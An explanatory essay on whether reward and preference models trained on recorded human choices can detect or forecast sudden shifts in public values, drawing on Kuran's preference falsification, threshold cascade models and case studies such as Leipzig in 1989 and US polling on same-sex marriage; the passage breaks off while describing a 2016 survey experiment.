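# Can preference models trained on past behavior anticipate sudden shifts in public values?

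## Preference models, hidden preferences and four kinds of anticipation

Public values can look settled for decades and then change within weeks. East German voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates, and around 99 percent usually accepted it, according to official statistics cited in *Never enough electoral fraud*. Even a check by opposition groups in Leipzig in May 1989 put acceptance at 90.16 percent, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *May 7, 1989*. Five months later, more than 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the government, and a month after that the Berlin Wall came down, as Bierbach (2019) recounts in *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany*.

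In the summer of 1989, a model fitted to everything on record about what East Germans chose, said and approved would have predicted more of the same. Whether any model of that kind could have done better, and in what respect, matters now because developers use preference models to shape how AI systems behave. A preference model is any model fitted to human choices or judgments to predict or score what people prefer. A reward model is a preference model used as the training signal for an AI system.

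### How a reward model learns from choices

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to train a preference model. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such pairs. They then add a small output layer to a language model so that it gives each answer a single score, r. Training adjusts this model until the chosen answer in a pair tends to score higher than the rejected one.

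The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. It gives every item a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and supposes that a judge picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) turns this into

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 90 out of 100 people pick answer A, the formula reproduces that share when the gap between the two scores is about 2.2, since 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)) is roughly 0.90. The scores could be 2.2 and 0 or 12.2 and 10, because only the difference enters the formula. During training, each person's choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. At a gap of 2.2, each person who picks A adds about 0.1 and each person who picks B adds about 2.3. The total for these 100 people is lowest at this gap.

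The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. If 40 of the 90 picked A only because a supervisor was watching, the fitted gap is still 2.2, although the same 100 people would have split evenly in secret, giving a gap of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward models in general as proxies built from comparisons, not absolute measures. The score reflects whatever the annotators were responding to in the cases they saw, and the data do not fully determine it in other cases.

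Three families of methods use such data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model to make chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones, which implicitly fits a Bradley-Terry model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain sequences of observed actions.

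The judge can also be an AI model. Lambert says that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now consist of ratings by a strong AI model, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest systems. Human preferences then affect training indirectly, through whatever shaped the judging model. Developers also train on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but no program can check the answer to a contested question of value.

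Preference models are also used outside chatbots. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children, and used the Bradley-Terry formula with each patient's score as a weighted sum of the features. The weights summarize how much each feature counts for a given participant. In all these applications, the fitted numbers stay fixed until someone refits the model, whereas values can drift or jump, as they do in the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026).

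### Private and public preferences

The economist Timur Kuran supplied much of the vocabulary for the gap between what people want and what they show. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. A public preference is what the person says or does when others can see. Preference falsification means stating a public preference that differs from the private one because of perceived social pressure. In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for a public stand against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves, and this discomfort grows with the distance between the two preferences.

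By this definition, a vote cast on a ballot paper is not necessarily private. The online archive Stasi-Mediathek explains that East Germans who approved of the list only had to fold the paper and drop it in the box, while those who rejected it had to enter a booth and cross out every name. Onlookers could guess a good deal about how people voted from who went into the booth.

Preference falsification is distinct from pluralistic ignorance, a shared mistake about what most others privately prefer, though the two often occur together. Suppose a team of ten goes out for drinks every Friday. In a secret ballot, eight would vote to stop, but when the manager asks around the table, all ten say they enjoy it. The eight are falsifying their preferences. If each of them also believes that most of the others are sincere, the team is also in a state of pluralistic ignorance.

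Either condition can occur without the other, so a remedy for one does not always fix the other. If someone had run the ballot and read out the result, that would have corrected the mistaken beliefs but left the manager's influence unchanged, and the eight might have kept telling the manager how much they liked the evenings. Before the first outing, when nobody had voiced an opinion, all ten could already have misjudged what the rest thought without anyone having misstated their own view.

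The idea of pluralistic ignorance is older than Kuran's work. *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the fall of the East European governments, traces the term in its notes to a community study Richard Schanck published in 1932, and the idea to Floyd Allport, who wrote in 1924 of an "impression of universality". The article argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of the political order and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

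Lying and keeping quiet affect a preference model differently. If a team member who dislikes the Friday drinks says nothing, the data lack that person's view, but if they praise the drinks, the model fits the false praise like any other data.

Hidden preferences also differ from absent ones, which have received more attention from AI researchers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three assumptions behind the standard method: people have a preference about the answers they compare, the labeling task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal where people disagree. They doubt the first two. People often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot based on what the wording brings to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for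 18.6 percent of prompts.

Checking whether answers are consistent is a sensible way to detect missing opinions but a poor way to detect concealed ones. Someone who hides the same view from the same audience will give the same answer each time, however the question is worded, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat this stability as one mark of a genuine preference. Falsification violates their second assumption but not their first, because the person has a firm preference and the task records a different one.

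Experimental evidence indicates that the preferences people express can change while their underlying preferences stay the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes three ways of bringing people's stated choices closer to the choice model that an algorithm assumes: showing them the quantities on which the model depends, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. Each type of intervention had a significant effect for at least one choice model, and the researchers did not set out to change what participants valued. The interventions relied on an interface and some instruction, so the results don't show how far fear or social disapproval would separate what people express from what they prefer.

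### Disclosure, conversion and cohort replacement

Recorded answers can change for different reasons. Suppose all ten members of another team speak well of the Friday drinks one year, and only two do so the next. One possibility is disclosure, in which people begin to express what they already preferred, perhaps because a colleague spoke up first. Another is conversion, in which people's private preferences change, perhaps because the bar has become too loud for members who used to enjoy it. A third is cohort replacement, in which older members leave and younger ones with different tastes take their places.

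Yearly totals look the same in all of these cases. Following the same individuals over time helps identify cohort replacement, in which the total changes although no individual's answer does. Distinguishing disclosure from conversion is harder. It requires measuring private preferences before the change, since people who were content then may have good reason to deny it afterwards.

Kuran treats private preferences as given in the 1989 model, which rules out conversion, but not every switch in the model is a disclosure. During the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79, many supporters of the Shah, the country's monarch, went over to the opposition as his defeat came to look likely. On Kuran's account, those who privately preferred him most strongly held out longest because they found it hardest to pretend otherwise. Some people thus begin to falsify their preferences just as others stop. Fixed private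 preferences are a simplification that Kuran relaxes elsewhere. In the notes to *Now out of Never*, he refers to his further argument that falsification distorts public discussion and, through it, what people come to prefer in private. If so, disclosure by some can convert others, who hear objections that nobody had dared to make to them before. Large shifts in public values are likely to involve a mixture of these changes.

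The mixture limits what anyone could have found out in advance. Before a disclosure, people already hold the preferences they will later reveal, and a good enough survey method could detect them. Before a conversion, even a perfectly anonymous survey would show only the old view, so a forecaster would have to reason from whatever might change people's minds, such as new arguments or events. Cohort replacement is the easiest to anticipate, because researchers can measure the ages of the population and the views of the young, but it rarely produces sudden shifts.

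### What it would mean to anticipate a shift

"Anticipate" can refer to four different tasks, and a preference model can succeed at one but fail at another. Preference models are tested on each task in the following sections.

A model may represent the hidden preference, which requires no forecast because the preference already exists. For the team whose members conceal their dislike of Friday drinks, such a model would predict ten approving answers around the table and two in a secret ballot. An ordinary reward model gives an answer to a given prompt a single score. It could make both predictions only if its input specified who was listening and its training data included people's private answers or other evidence of what those answers would be.

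Forecasting the direction means predicting which way public preferences will move if they move. Where the change is a disclosure, a forecaster who knows the hidden preferences can largely predict the direction, because public answers will tend to move toward private ones. A forecaster without access to what people conceal might still get the direction right by extending a trend among younger people or judging that one side has the stronger arguments.

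Forecasting the timing is a separate problem, as Kuran's account of the Iranian Revolution illustrates. Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah from exile, must have had little doubt about which way a revolution would go. Yet in the spring of 1978, less than a year before the monarchy ended, he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. The CIA had judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977. Kuran's *Now out of Never* predicts that political revolutions will inevitably continue to surprise the world. Any test of timing also has to account for the fact that always predicting "no change this year" would be right nearly every year, so a high rate of correct predictions proves little.

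The remaining task is to notice the shift soon after it starts. This takes fresh data and a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation, but no foresight. A method does well if it detects shifts quickly and raises few false alarms. Ordinary variation can be considerable. Keswani and colleagues gave more than 400 people the same kidney scenarios several times over up to two weeks, and on average participants changed their answer to a repeated scenario about 6 to 20 percent of the time. Some seemed to have settled on simpler rules, while others varied in ways that looked random. Random changes mostly cancel out across a large group, whereas in a shift most changes go the same way. Pooled answers can therefore reveal a shift that no single person's record would show, provided that people have begun to answer differently in the setting where the model's data are collected.

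## How hidden preferences surface all at once

People who hide a preference often watch what others do before deciding whether to keep hiding it. One person speaking openly can therefore lead others to do the same, and a small disturbance can change what almost everyone says. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the best-known mathematical model of this process in 1978, and about a decade later Kuran combined it with preference falsification.

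### Thresholds and cascades

In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Suppose a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, one person throws a stone and the other 99 look on. *Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds*, which presents a later model that does not take thresholds as given, draws the lesson from Granovetter that even someone who knew everybody's preferences would still have a great deal to work out before knowing what the group would do.

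A chain of this kind is called a cascade. Much of the vocabulary is older than the model. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces terms such as "critical mass" and "contagion" to particle physics and epidemiology. One epidemiological model of how infections spread dates from 1927.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* uses a society of ten people, with thresholds as percentages of the population. Small changes in the list have very different effects:

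| Thresholds of the ten people (percent) | Dissent stops at |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10 percent |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90 percent |
| 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10 percent |
| 0, **10**, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20 percent |

With the thresholds in the top row, one person dissents regardless of what others do. That is 10 percent of the group, and everyone else needs at least 20 percent to join. Suppose a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's threshold to 10. The second person now joins, which brings the total to 20 percent. That is enough for the third person, 30 percent is enough for the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. Only the last person, with a threshold of 100, does not join.

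The bottom two rows show a society in which the third person's threshold is 30, so the same bad experience brings in only the second person.

One person in ten dissents in each society before the incident. A preference model fitted to what people say would be identical for the two societies, even though a single incident could lead nearly everyone in one of them to dissent. Adding the results of a secret ballot might not help, because a person's threshold for dissenting depends on more than how they would vote.

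### Where thresholds come from

Kuran's 1989 model derives thresholds from what people gain and lose by speaking. It places every political position on a line from 0 to 1, with the government at 0 and the opposition at 1. A person has a private preference x and picks the public preference y that makes the following sum as large as possible:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

V is the person's total utility. R is reputational utility, the social rewards and punishments attached to y. N is integrity utility, which shrinks as the distance |x − y| grows. The sum leaves out any benefit from a change of government. People in the model ignore that benefit when they decide what to say, because one person's stand hardly affects who governs.

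Reputation depends on how much company a person has. Government supporters receive f(s), where s is the share of the population openly on their side, and opposition supporters receive F(S), where S is the opposition's share. Both functions rise with the size of the camp. Kuran assumes that nobody stays in between, so s = 1 − S. Since people must choose before they know S, they rely on the share they expect, Sᵉ. The two options are then worth:

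- supporting the government: f(1 − Sᵉ) + N(1 − x)
- supporting the opposition: F(Sᵉ) + N(x)

A person switches sides when the second amount exceeds the first. Suppose, for simplicity, that each function equals the value in its brackets. The switching threshold is then x = 1 − Sᵉ, where x is the person's private preference and Sᵉ is the expected size of the opposition. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 joins the opposition once they expect it to reach 20 percent, while someone at 0.6 waits until they expect 40 percent.

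Changing the incentives changes these thresholds even if nobody's private preference changes. If the government adds a bonus of 0.2 for its supporters, the person at 0.8 waits for 30 percent to speak out. If there is no bonus but integrity counts twice as much, the same person speaks out alone, while a loyalist at 0.2 never switches. A secret ballot would reveal x, but working out the threshold also requires knowing how heavily the pressure weighs. Kuran gives everyone the same functions f, F and N to keep the model simple. In reality people differ in how much they have to lose and how much they mind pretending, so two people who would vote the same way in secret can have very different thresholds.

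The next step goes from individuals to the population. Let x(Sᵉ) be the private preference at which a person is indifferent between the two sides, and let g(x) be the share of people whose private preferences lie above x. Kuran weights this share by influence, so that an army lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. The opposition's actual size is

S = g(x(Sᵉ))

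The opposition's size is in equilibrium when it matches the size people expect, so that S = Sᵉ. In one of Kuran's examples, people expect 70 percent to support the opposition, but at that level only the 20 percent with private preferences above 0.5 want to join. Expectations then fall, and support falls with them until it reaches zero, the only equilibrium in this example.

In another example, public opposition to the government has equilibria at 0, 50 and 80 percent of the population. If people expect opposition below 50 percent, it falls to 0, and if they expect more than that, it rises to 80, so 50 percent is the tipping point. In a second society, where people have lower thresholds for joining the opposition, the tipping point is 20 percent and opposition rises to 100. Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the resulting change minus the jump needed to reach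 the tipping point. This is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the first society and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second. The two societies look the same beforehand because everyone in both publicly supports the government.

If a society has a tipping point, news that many others are secretly discontented can push expectations past it. Reducing the pressure on dissenters lowers people's thresholds for open dissent, which can create a tipping point or remove the old equilibrium. According to Kuran, lighter repression did much to set off the French and Iranian revolutions, so a change that people welcome can trigger a sudden shift.

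In Kuran's model, by contrast, growing private discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself. He describes a case in which a fifth of the population fully supports the opposition in private but nobody says so. This result depends on his assumption that when everyone else is silent, the pressure to stay silent outweighs even the strongest conviction. In the ten-person society, one person always dissents, so a second person's growing discontent can be enough to start a revolution.

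### Why opinion jumps and may not return

A simple formula shows why gradual pressure can have a sudden effect. Let d be the share of people who dissent now, and let C(d) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than d. In the next round, the people who dissent are those whose thresholds the current share has reached:

d in the next round = C(d)

*Threshold Models* (2009), a teaching text, explains that the resting points are the values at which C(d) = d. A resting point is stable if the slope of C there is below 1, because a few extra dissenters bring in fewer people than their own number and the disturbance dies out. If the slope is above 1, the point is unstable, because each group of new dissenters brings in a larger number of people.

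Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 60 percent. Between those values, C(d) = 2(d − 0.1), and the tipping point is 20 percent. If the share starts at 25 percent, it rises to 30, 40, 60 and then 100 percent, but if it starts at 15 percent, it falls to 10 percent and then to zero.

More realistic thresholds cluster around an average. *Threshold Models* takes a bell curve with a mean of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points. Moving the mean while keeping the spread fixed gives these resting points:

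| Mean threshold | Low resting point | Tipping point | High resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | none | none | 99.9 percent |
| 36 percent | 8 percent | 17 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 40 percent | 3 percent | 29 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.1 percent | 71 percent | 97 percent |
| 64 percent | 0.1 percent | 83 percent | 92 percent |
| 65 percent | 0.1 percent | none | none |

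As fear eases and the mean falls from 40 to 36 percent, open dissent rises only from 3 to 8 percent, while the tipping point falls. The two meet at 12 percent when the mean is about 35.5 percent. Mathematicians call this merger a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Below that mean, the low stable level of dissent and the tipping point no longer exist, so dissent keeps rising until it reaches almost everyone.

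Even then the jump begins slowly. If the mean drops from 36 to 35 percent while 8 percent are dissenting, ten rounds raise dissent to about 14 percent, the next ten raise it to 70 percent, and two more bring in nearly everyone. The formula doesn't fix the length of a round, which could be a day in a city full of demonstrations or a year between surveys.

Restoring the old pressure does not end open dissent once it has spread. If the mean threshold goes back up to 40 percent after the jump, a resting point at 3 percent exists again, but dissent continues because 99.9 percent of people are already dissenting, far above the tipping point of 29 percent. The mean would have to pass 64.5 percent before open dissent collapsed. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. When the mean is between 35.5 and 64.5 percent, the same people with the same thresholds can sustain either near-silence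 or near-unanimous dissent, so a forecaster who knew every threshold would still need to know what had happened before to predict which one to expect.

Some people in the high state joined only under pressure. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on people who took part in the revolution. The new rulers have just seen how quickly apparent loyalty can vanish, so they have reason to doubt their own supporters.

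Authorities can also change the thresholds in a population by removing people from it. In one example in *Threshold Models*, two thirds of a group take part in an activity until someone expels all members with thresholds below 50 percent. Of those who remain, 24 percent had been taking part, but this is below all of their thresholds, so they stop and participation falls to zero. *Threshold Models* suggests that similar reasoning lay behind the Soviet practice of exiling dissidents to Siberia.

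### Chance, networks and changing minds

The smooth curve C(d) suits a large population, but in a small one the outcome also depends on luck. Suppose ten people each independently have a threshold from 0 to 9 others, with every value equally likely. The chance that all ten end up acting is about 24 percent. For 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, it is less than 3 percent. Granovetter's crowd, with exactly one person at each step, is rare. Even a perfect survey estimate of the distribution of thresholds would not show the gaps that stop a particular chain.

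People also respond mainly to those they can see. Makowsky and Rubin (2011), in *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, simulated 1,600 citizens on a grid. Each citizen balances a private preference against the positions of two authorities and the average behavior of eight contacts. Citizens choose the contacts within reach whose behavior is closest to their own private preference. Those with a reach of one square have only eight neighbors and therefore no choice, while those with a reach of four squares have 80 candidates and can find others who think as they do.

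At step 20 of each run, a shock makes some citizens care more about their private preferences. Over 42,000 runs, when citizens had a longer reach, they falsified their preferences less before the shock, and a smaller shock was enough to change institutions. Reach made the most difference when the shock affected 40 to 60 percent of the population. Strengthening the central authority increased falsification, and it reduced later institutional change where contacts were local but increased it where they were far-flung. Makowsky and Rubin see this as a reason centralized governments restrict the media and the internet. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, though its shocks are much larger than the single altered threshold in the ten-person example.

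How much people know about society as a whole may also matter. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* calls the original statement of Kuran's theory incompletely specified and describes a computer simulation of it. The simulated citizens differ in how inclined they are to speak out, and the simulation varies their "zone of knowledge." With some refinements, it reproduces the rare but sweeping cascades that the theory is meant to explain.

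Private preferences stay fixed in Makowsky and Rubin's simulation, whereas real people may come to believe what they keep hearing and repeating. The speed of this process determines how long a hidden disagreement lasts. If people who publicly support an official view move 1 percent of the remaining distance toward it in each round, half of their original disagreement survives after 69 rounds. At 10 percent a round, less than half survives after seven. Slow adjustment leaves concealed dissent that a shock can bring into the open, but after fast adjustment people sincerely hold the official view, so a later reversal would require them to change their minds. After a cascade, the same process can strengthen support for the new view as people who joined under pressure gradually come to accept it.

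### Objections to cascade theory

Most cascade models assume that a larger protest is safer for each person in it. Slee (2012) doubts this in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, an essay written after the Arab uprisings. A government can ignore a small protest but not a large one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew. People may join a large protest because it matters more than a small one.

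Kuran's equations can account for part of this objection. The reward F(S) includes camaraderie and a sense of importance, so it can rise with the size of the crowd even if the danger also rises. If the danger eventually outweighs the reward, the model needs a second threshold above which a person drops out. *Threshold Models* works through such a case, in which participation settles at 73 percent. Without the upper thresholds, everyone would take part.

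Slee also objects that models built from individuals and networks give little attention to organizations, institutions, symbols and shared identity because these are hard to express in such terms. This is only partly true of how Kuran's 1989 article treats leaders. Kuran gives them three tasks: convincing people that discontent is widespread, changing private preferences, and making it more rewarding to join. Khomeini organized strikes and demonstrations to make it seem that an overwhelming majority opposed the Shah, and he urged his followers not to attack soldiers, whose support mattered more than civilians' support.

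Later work has added organization to the theory. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to influence what the public believes about the level of antigovernment feeling. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it will not. Organization thus fits into cascade theory wherever it changes beliefs or incentives. Identity and symbols are harder to include. A modeler can count loyalty to a group as part of reputation or integrity, but the equations do not explain how that loyalty forms or why it attaches to one cause and not another.

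A greater problem for forecasters is that researchers usually infer hidden preferences and thresholds after the event. Slee argues that before an uprising, a nation of people who falsify their preferences looks politically the same as a nation of contented citizens. Writers can therefore easily read their own opinions into other people's silence, and Slee suspects Kuran of doing so when he describes Americans as hiding their misgivings about affirmative action. Slee also quotes an essay by Xavier Marquez, who doubts that "genuine" support for a ruler can sensibly be separated from the threats, rewards and beliefs that produce obedience.

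Kuran's definition offers an answer to Marquez, since it is meaningful to ask how people would vote in a secret ballot even if none is held. Evidence of hidden discontent can also exist before an uprising without being public. The notes to *Now out of Never* cite surveys from 1983 on how people in five East European countries would vote. They also quote the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion, which reminded researchers in every issue not to show it even to friends and acquaintances. Slee's argument holds for observers who can see only public behavior, so it also applies to a preference model trained only on that behavior.

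Thresholds are harder to measure than private preferences, because a ballot does not show how many others would have to speak out before the voter would. In 1989 Kuran pointed to work at the Allensbach Institute in Germany on detecting changes in private preferences and measuring what makes them differ from public ones. He hoped that it might soon be possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He also warned that announcing that this potential was high could set off a revolution, or prompt the government to prevent one.

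## Documented rapid shifts and what lay behind them

A threshold model can reproduce a sudden shift, but this doesn't establish that hidden preferences caused any particular shift. Across five well-documented cases, the evidence on what people privately thought and the likely causes both vary widely.

### East Germany in 1989

In June 1953, 500,000 East Germans joined an uprising that the government put down violently, and mass demonstrations were then unheard of for 36 years, as Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). On September 25, 1989, about 5,000 people marched along Leipzig's ring road after prayers at St. Nicholas' Church. The police were apparently taken by surprise and did not intervene. Up to 20,000 marched the following Monday, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* and *October 2, 1989*.

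The danger was greatest on October 9. Local party leaders and police had prepared for violence, and Erich Honecker, the country's leader, had a secret order in force on how to deal with "riots." Yet 70,000 people came, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*. Turnout more than tripled in a week when marching looked more dangerous, which supports Slee's doubt that people join large protests because they are safer. The authorities held back that evening, and later marches were even larger. German History in Documents and Images puts the crowd on October 23 at an estimated 250,000. By Lohmann's figures, turnout peaked on November 6 at more than 300,000, which was 60 times the size of the first march six weeks earlier.

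Few West Germans expected the reunification that took place on October 3, 1990. In a 1989 survey, 6 percent were sure that the two German states would unite in the foreseeable future, and 17 percent thought it probable, according to German History in Documents and Images. Reforms in the Soviet Union and Poland had already raised hopes by then. In 1983, only 7 percent had given either answer.

In February and March 1990, Kuran also had the Allensbach Institute ask East Germans a question about the upheaval. Surveys taken after an event probably overstate how many people saw it coming. *Now out of Never* cites experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was.

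Much of the discontent was probably older than the marches. Tens of thousands of people left the country through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1989, only months after almost everyone had officially accepted the single list of candidates. Some of those who left must have accepted it too. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig also ran anonymous polls, in which young people filled in written questionnaires, usually more than 1,000 at a time. The samples were not representative by Western standards, but the method was closer to a secret ballot than the election was.

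Disclosure may still be only part of the explanation. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994) examines 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In Kuran's 1989 model, a growing crowd makes it more attractive for people to voice a preference they already have. In Lohmann's model, the crowd also gives people evidence about how bad the government is, because each person knows a little and those who march reveal some of what they know. A march may therefore convert someone who had thought the government tolerable, as well as encourage existing opponents to speak. It has more effect if more people come than the public expected, and if they include moderates as well as people who would protest in any case.

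Lohmann's account also explains why the marches later died out. Once the information was public, another march added little to it. A model fitted only to protest turnout could have wrongly classified this decline as returning support for the old order.

Opp, Voss and Gern's *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995) used a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents from late 1990 to study why people had marched. They concluded that political discontent, but not economic discontent, was a major cause of taking part. Many respondents said they had believed their own participation could make a difference, which Opp and colleagues took as evidence that people protest because they overestimate their influence. Lohmann objects that respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, so the potential for hindsight bias was enormous.

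Lohmann adds that people can have reason to protest without overestimating their influence. Suppose that ten people live under a government that falls if at least three of them protest. The cost of protesting differs from person to person and is equally likely to be anything from zero up to the full value of a new government. Each person protests if this cost is less than the value of a new government multiplied by the chance that exactly two of the other nine will turn out, since only then does one more protester decide the matter. Three patterns of behavior are consistent with everyone's expectations:

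- nobody protests, and the government survives
- each person protests with a probability of 3.6 percent, and the government falls about 0.5 percent of the time
- each person protests with a probability of 28 percent, and the government falls about 57 percent of the time

As in Kuran's examples, the same preferences are compatible with very different outcomes.

Historians who try to reconstruct East German opinion, like people who build preference models, have to work from records that can misrepresent what people wanted. Gieseke (2015) points out that citizens who petitioned the authorities had to express their wishes in terms that suited the system, which narrowed the range of topics and encouraged artful wording within the limits of what could be said. In later interviews, the troubles that followed unification affected how people remembered East Germany, and researchers have almost always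 interviewed people who stayed in the East, although millions left.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed over decades. When the polling company Gallup first asked about it in 1996, 27 percent of adults thought it should be legal. The share reached 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). That was a rise of 44 points in 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year.

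Under any realistic figures, cohort replacement explains only part of the rise, and many people must have changed their answers. As a rough calculation, if adult life lasts about 60 years, one adult in 60 dies each year and a young person takes their place, which replaces about 43 percent of adults over 26 years. Replacement could account for the whole rise only if practically everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who came of age supported it. If, for illustration, support was 25 percent among those who died and 75 percent among those who came of age, replacement would explain about 22 points, half of the rise.

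The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that disclosure was a large part of the shift in views on same-sex marriage. In an interview excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist, he says that many heterosexuals who had no objection to same-sex marriage were "closeted, too." His example is his mother, who talked as if she were homophobic until she decided that this was ridiculous. He says the same of many millions of people, but a recollection about one person is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

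Sunstein also says that some people had hardly thought about the matter until change looked possible. These people had no firm preference to disclose, and Gallup's totals can't separate them from people who hid their views. An indirect method such as a list experiment, which lets people report a sensitive view without identifying it as their own, could have helped tell them apart if researchers had used it early enough.

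Support has since fallen, to 69 percent in 2024 and 65 percent in May 2026. If it had kept rising at its average rate up to 2022, it would have been about 78 percent in 2026. Most of the decline occurred among Republicans, whose support fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, by Gallup's figures, and to 37 percent in 2026. Support among Democrats was 87 percent in both 2022 and 2026.

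Cohort replacement is too slow to explain an 18-point drop in four years, since by the same rough calculation it would have replaced only about 7 percent of adults. Some supporters may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would lower the party's figure without anyone changing their mind about marriage. But the national figure also fell, by six points, and movement between parties cannot explain that.

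Answers to a related question changed more abruptly. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, then dropped to 64 percent within a year and was 62 percent in 2026. Among Republicans, it has fallen 21 points since 2022, to 35 percent, about where it was between 2005 and 2014.

Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programs. These leaders may have persuaded some Republicans, or made it easier for others to voice an objection they had kept to themselves. They may also have made support harder to admit, in which case some who now say they are opposed are falsifying their preferences. All three effects would produce the same survey figures, but opinion might respond differently in each case if the political pressure eased.

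### Saudi men and women's work

In Saudi Arabia, researchers measured private preferences before trying to change behavior. Social norms required a woman to get approval from a male guardian, usually her husband or father, before taking a job. Fewer than 15 percent of women and girls over 15 were in the labor market in 2017, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*. From these facts alone, an observer might well have concluded that most husbands objected to their wives working.

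Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether they supported women working outside the home and how many other men they thought did. The vast majority supported it. *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021), a study set in Qatar, gives the Saudi figure as 87 percent. But the men substantially underestimated support among other men, even their own neighbors, which makes this a nearly pure case of pluralistic ignorance.

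The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of the men how much support there really was, which made them more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. The researchers made signing up costly so that men wouldn't do it just to seem agreeable. Bursztyn and colleagues report that four months later, applications and interviews for work outside the home were more common among the wives of the men who had learned the true figure. In a separate experiment with a local company, telling women the actual level of support also led some of them to switch their choice of job.

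Because the information was randomly assigned, the experiment shows that mistaken beliefs about others were holding some couples back. It is less clear why the information had this effect. Men who already approved may have felt free to act on their view, which would be disclosure. Others may have followed what they had just learned was the majority position, whatever they privately thought. With support as high as 87 percent, far more men could have responded in the first way, but the average effect doesn't distinguish between the two responses.

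People's answers also depend on which question they are asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women's employment. However, the pattern of answers was markedly different on three questions about how women's employment affects the family. Someone can approve of women working in general and still have misgivings about its effects at home, so a single figure for private support may leave out much of what matters to a couple's decision.

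This study followed about 500 men, not a national upheaval, but it provides direct evidence that a privately held view can be the majority view without people realizing it, and that learning this can change behavior within months. A preference model fitted to the couples' earlier decisions would have indicated that husbands did not want their wives to work outside the home. That would have been wrong for most of the men, and the model's predictions would have failed as soon as the men learned one another's views.

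### Anti-immigrant views after the 2016 election

People sometimes conceal views that are less tolerant than those they express. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, studied whether Donald Trump's rise made Americans more willing to express xenophobic views in front of others.

The Dangerous Speech Project's *New Evidence on Elections and Norm Change* describes how researchers surveyed people in states that Trump was almost certain to win, in the two weeks before the election. The researchers offered participants money for authorizing a donation to an anti-immigration group. The researchers would make the donation themselves, so participants who refused gave up a reward. Some participants expected their decision to be anonymous, while others expected the surveyor to see it.

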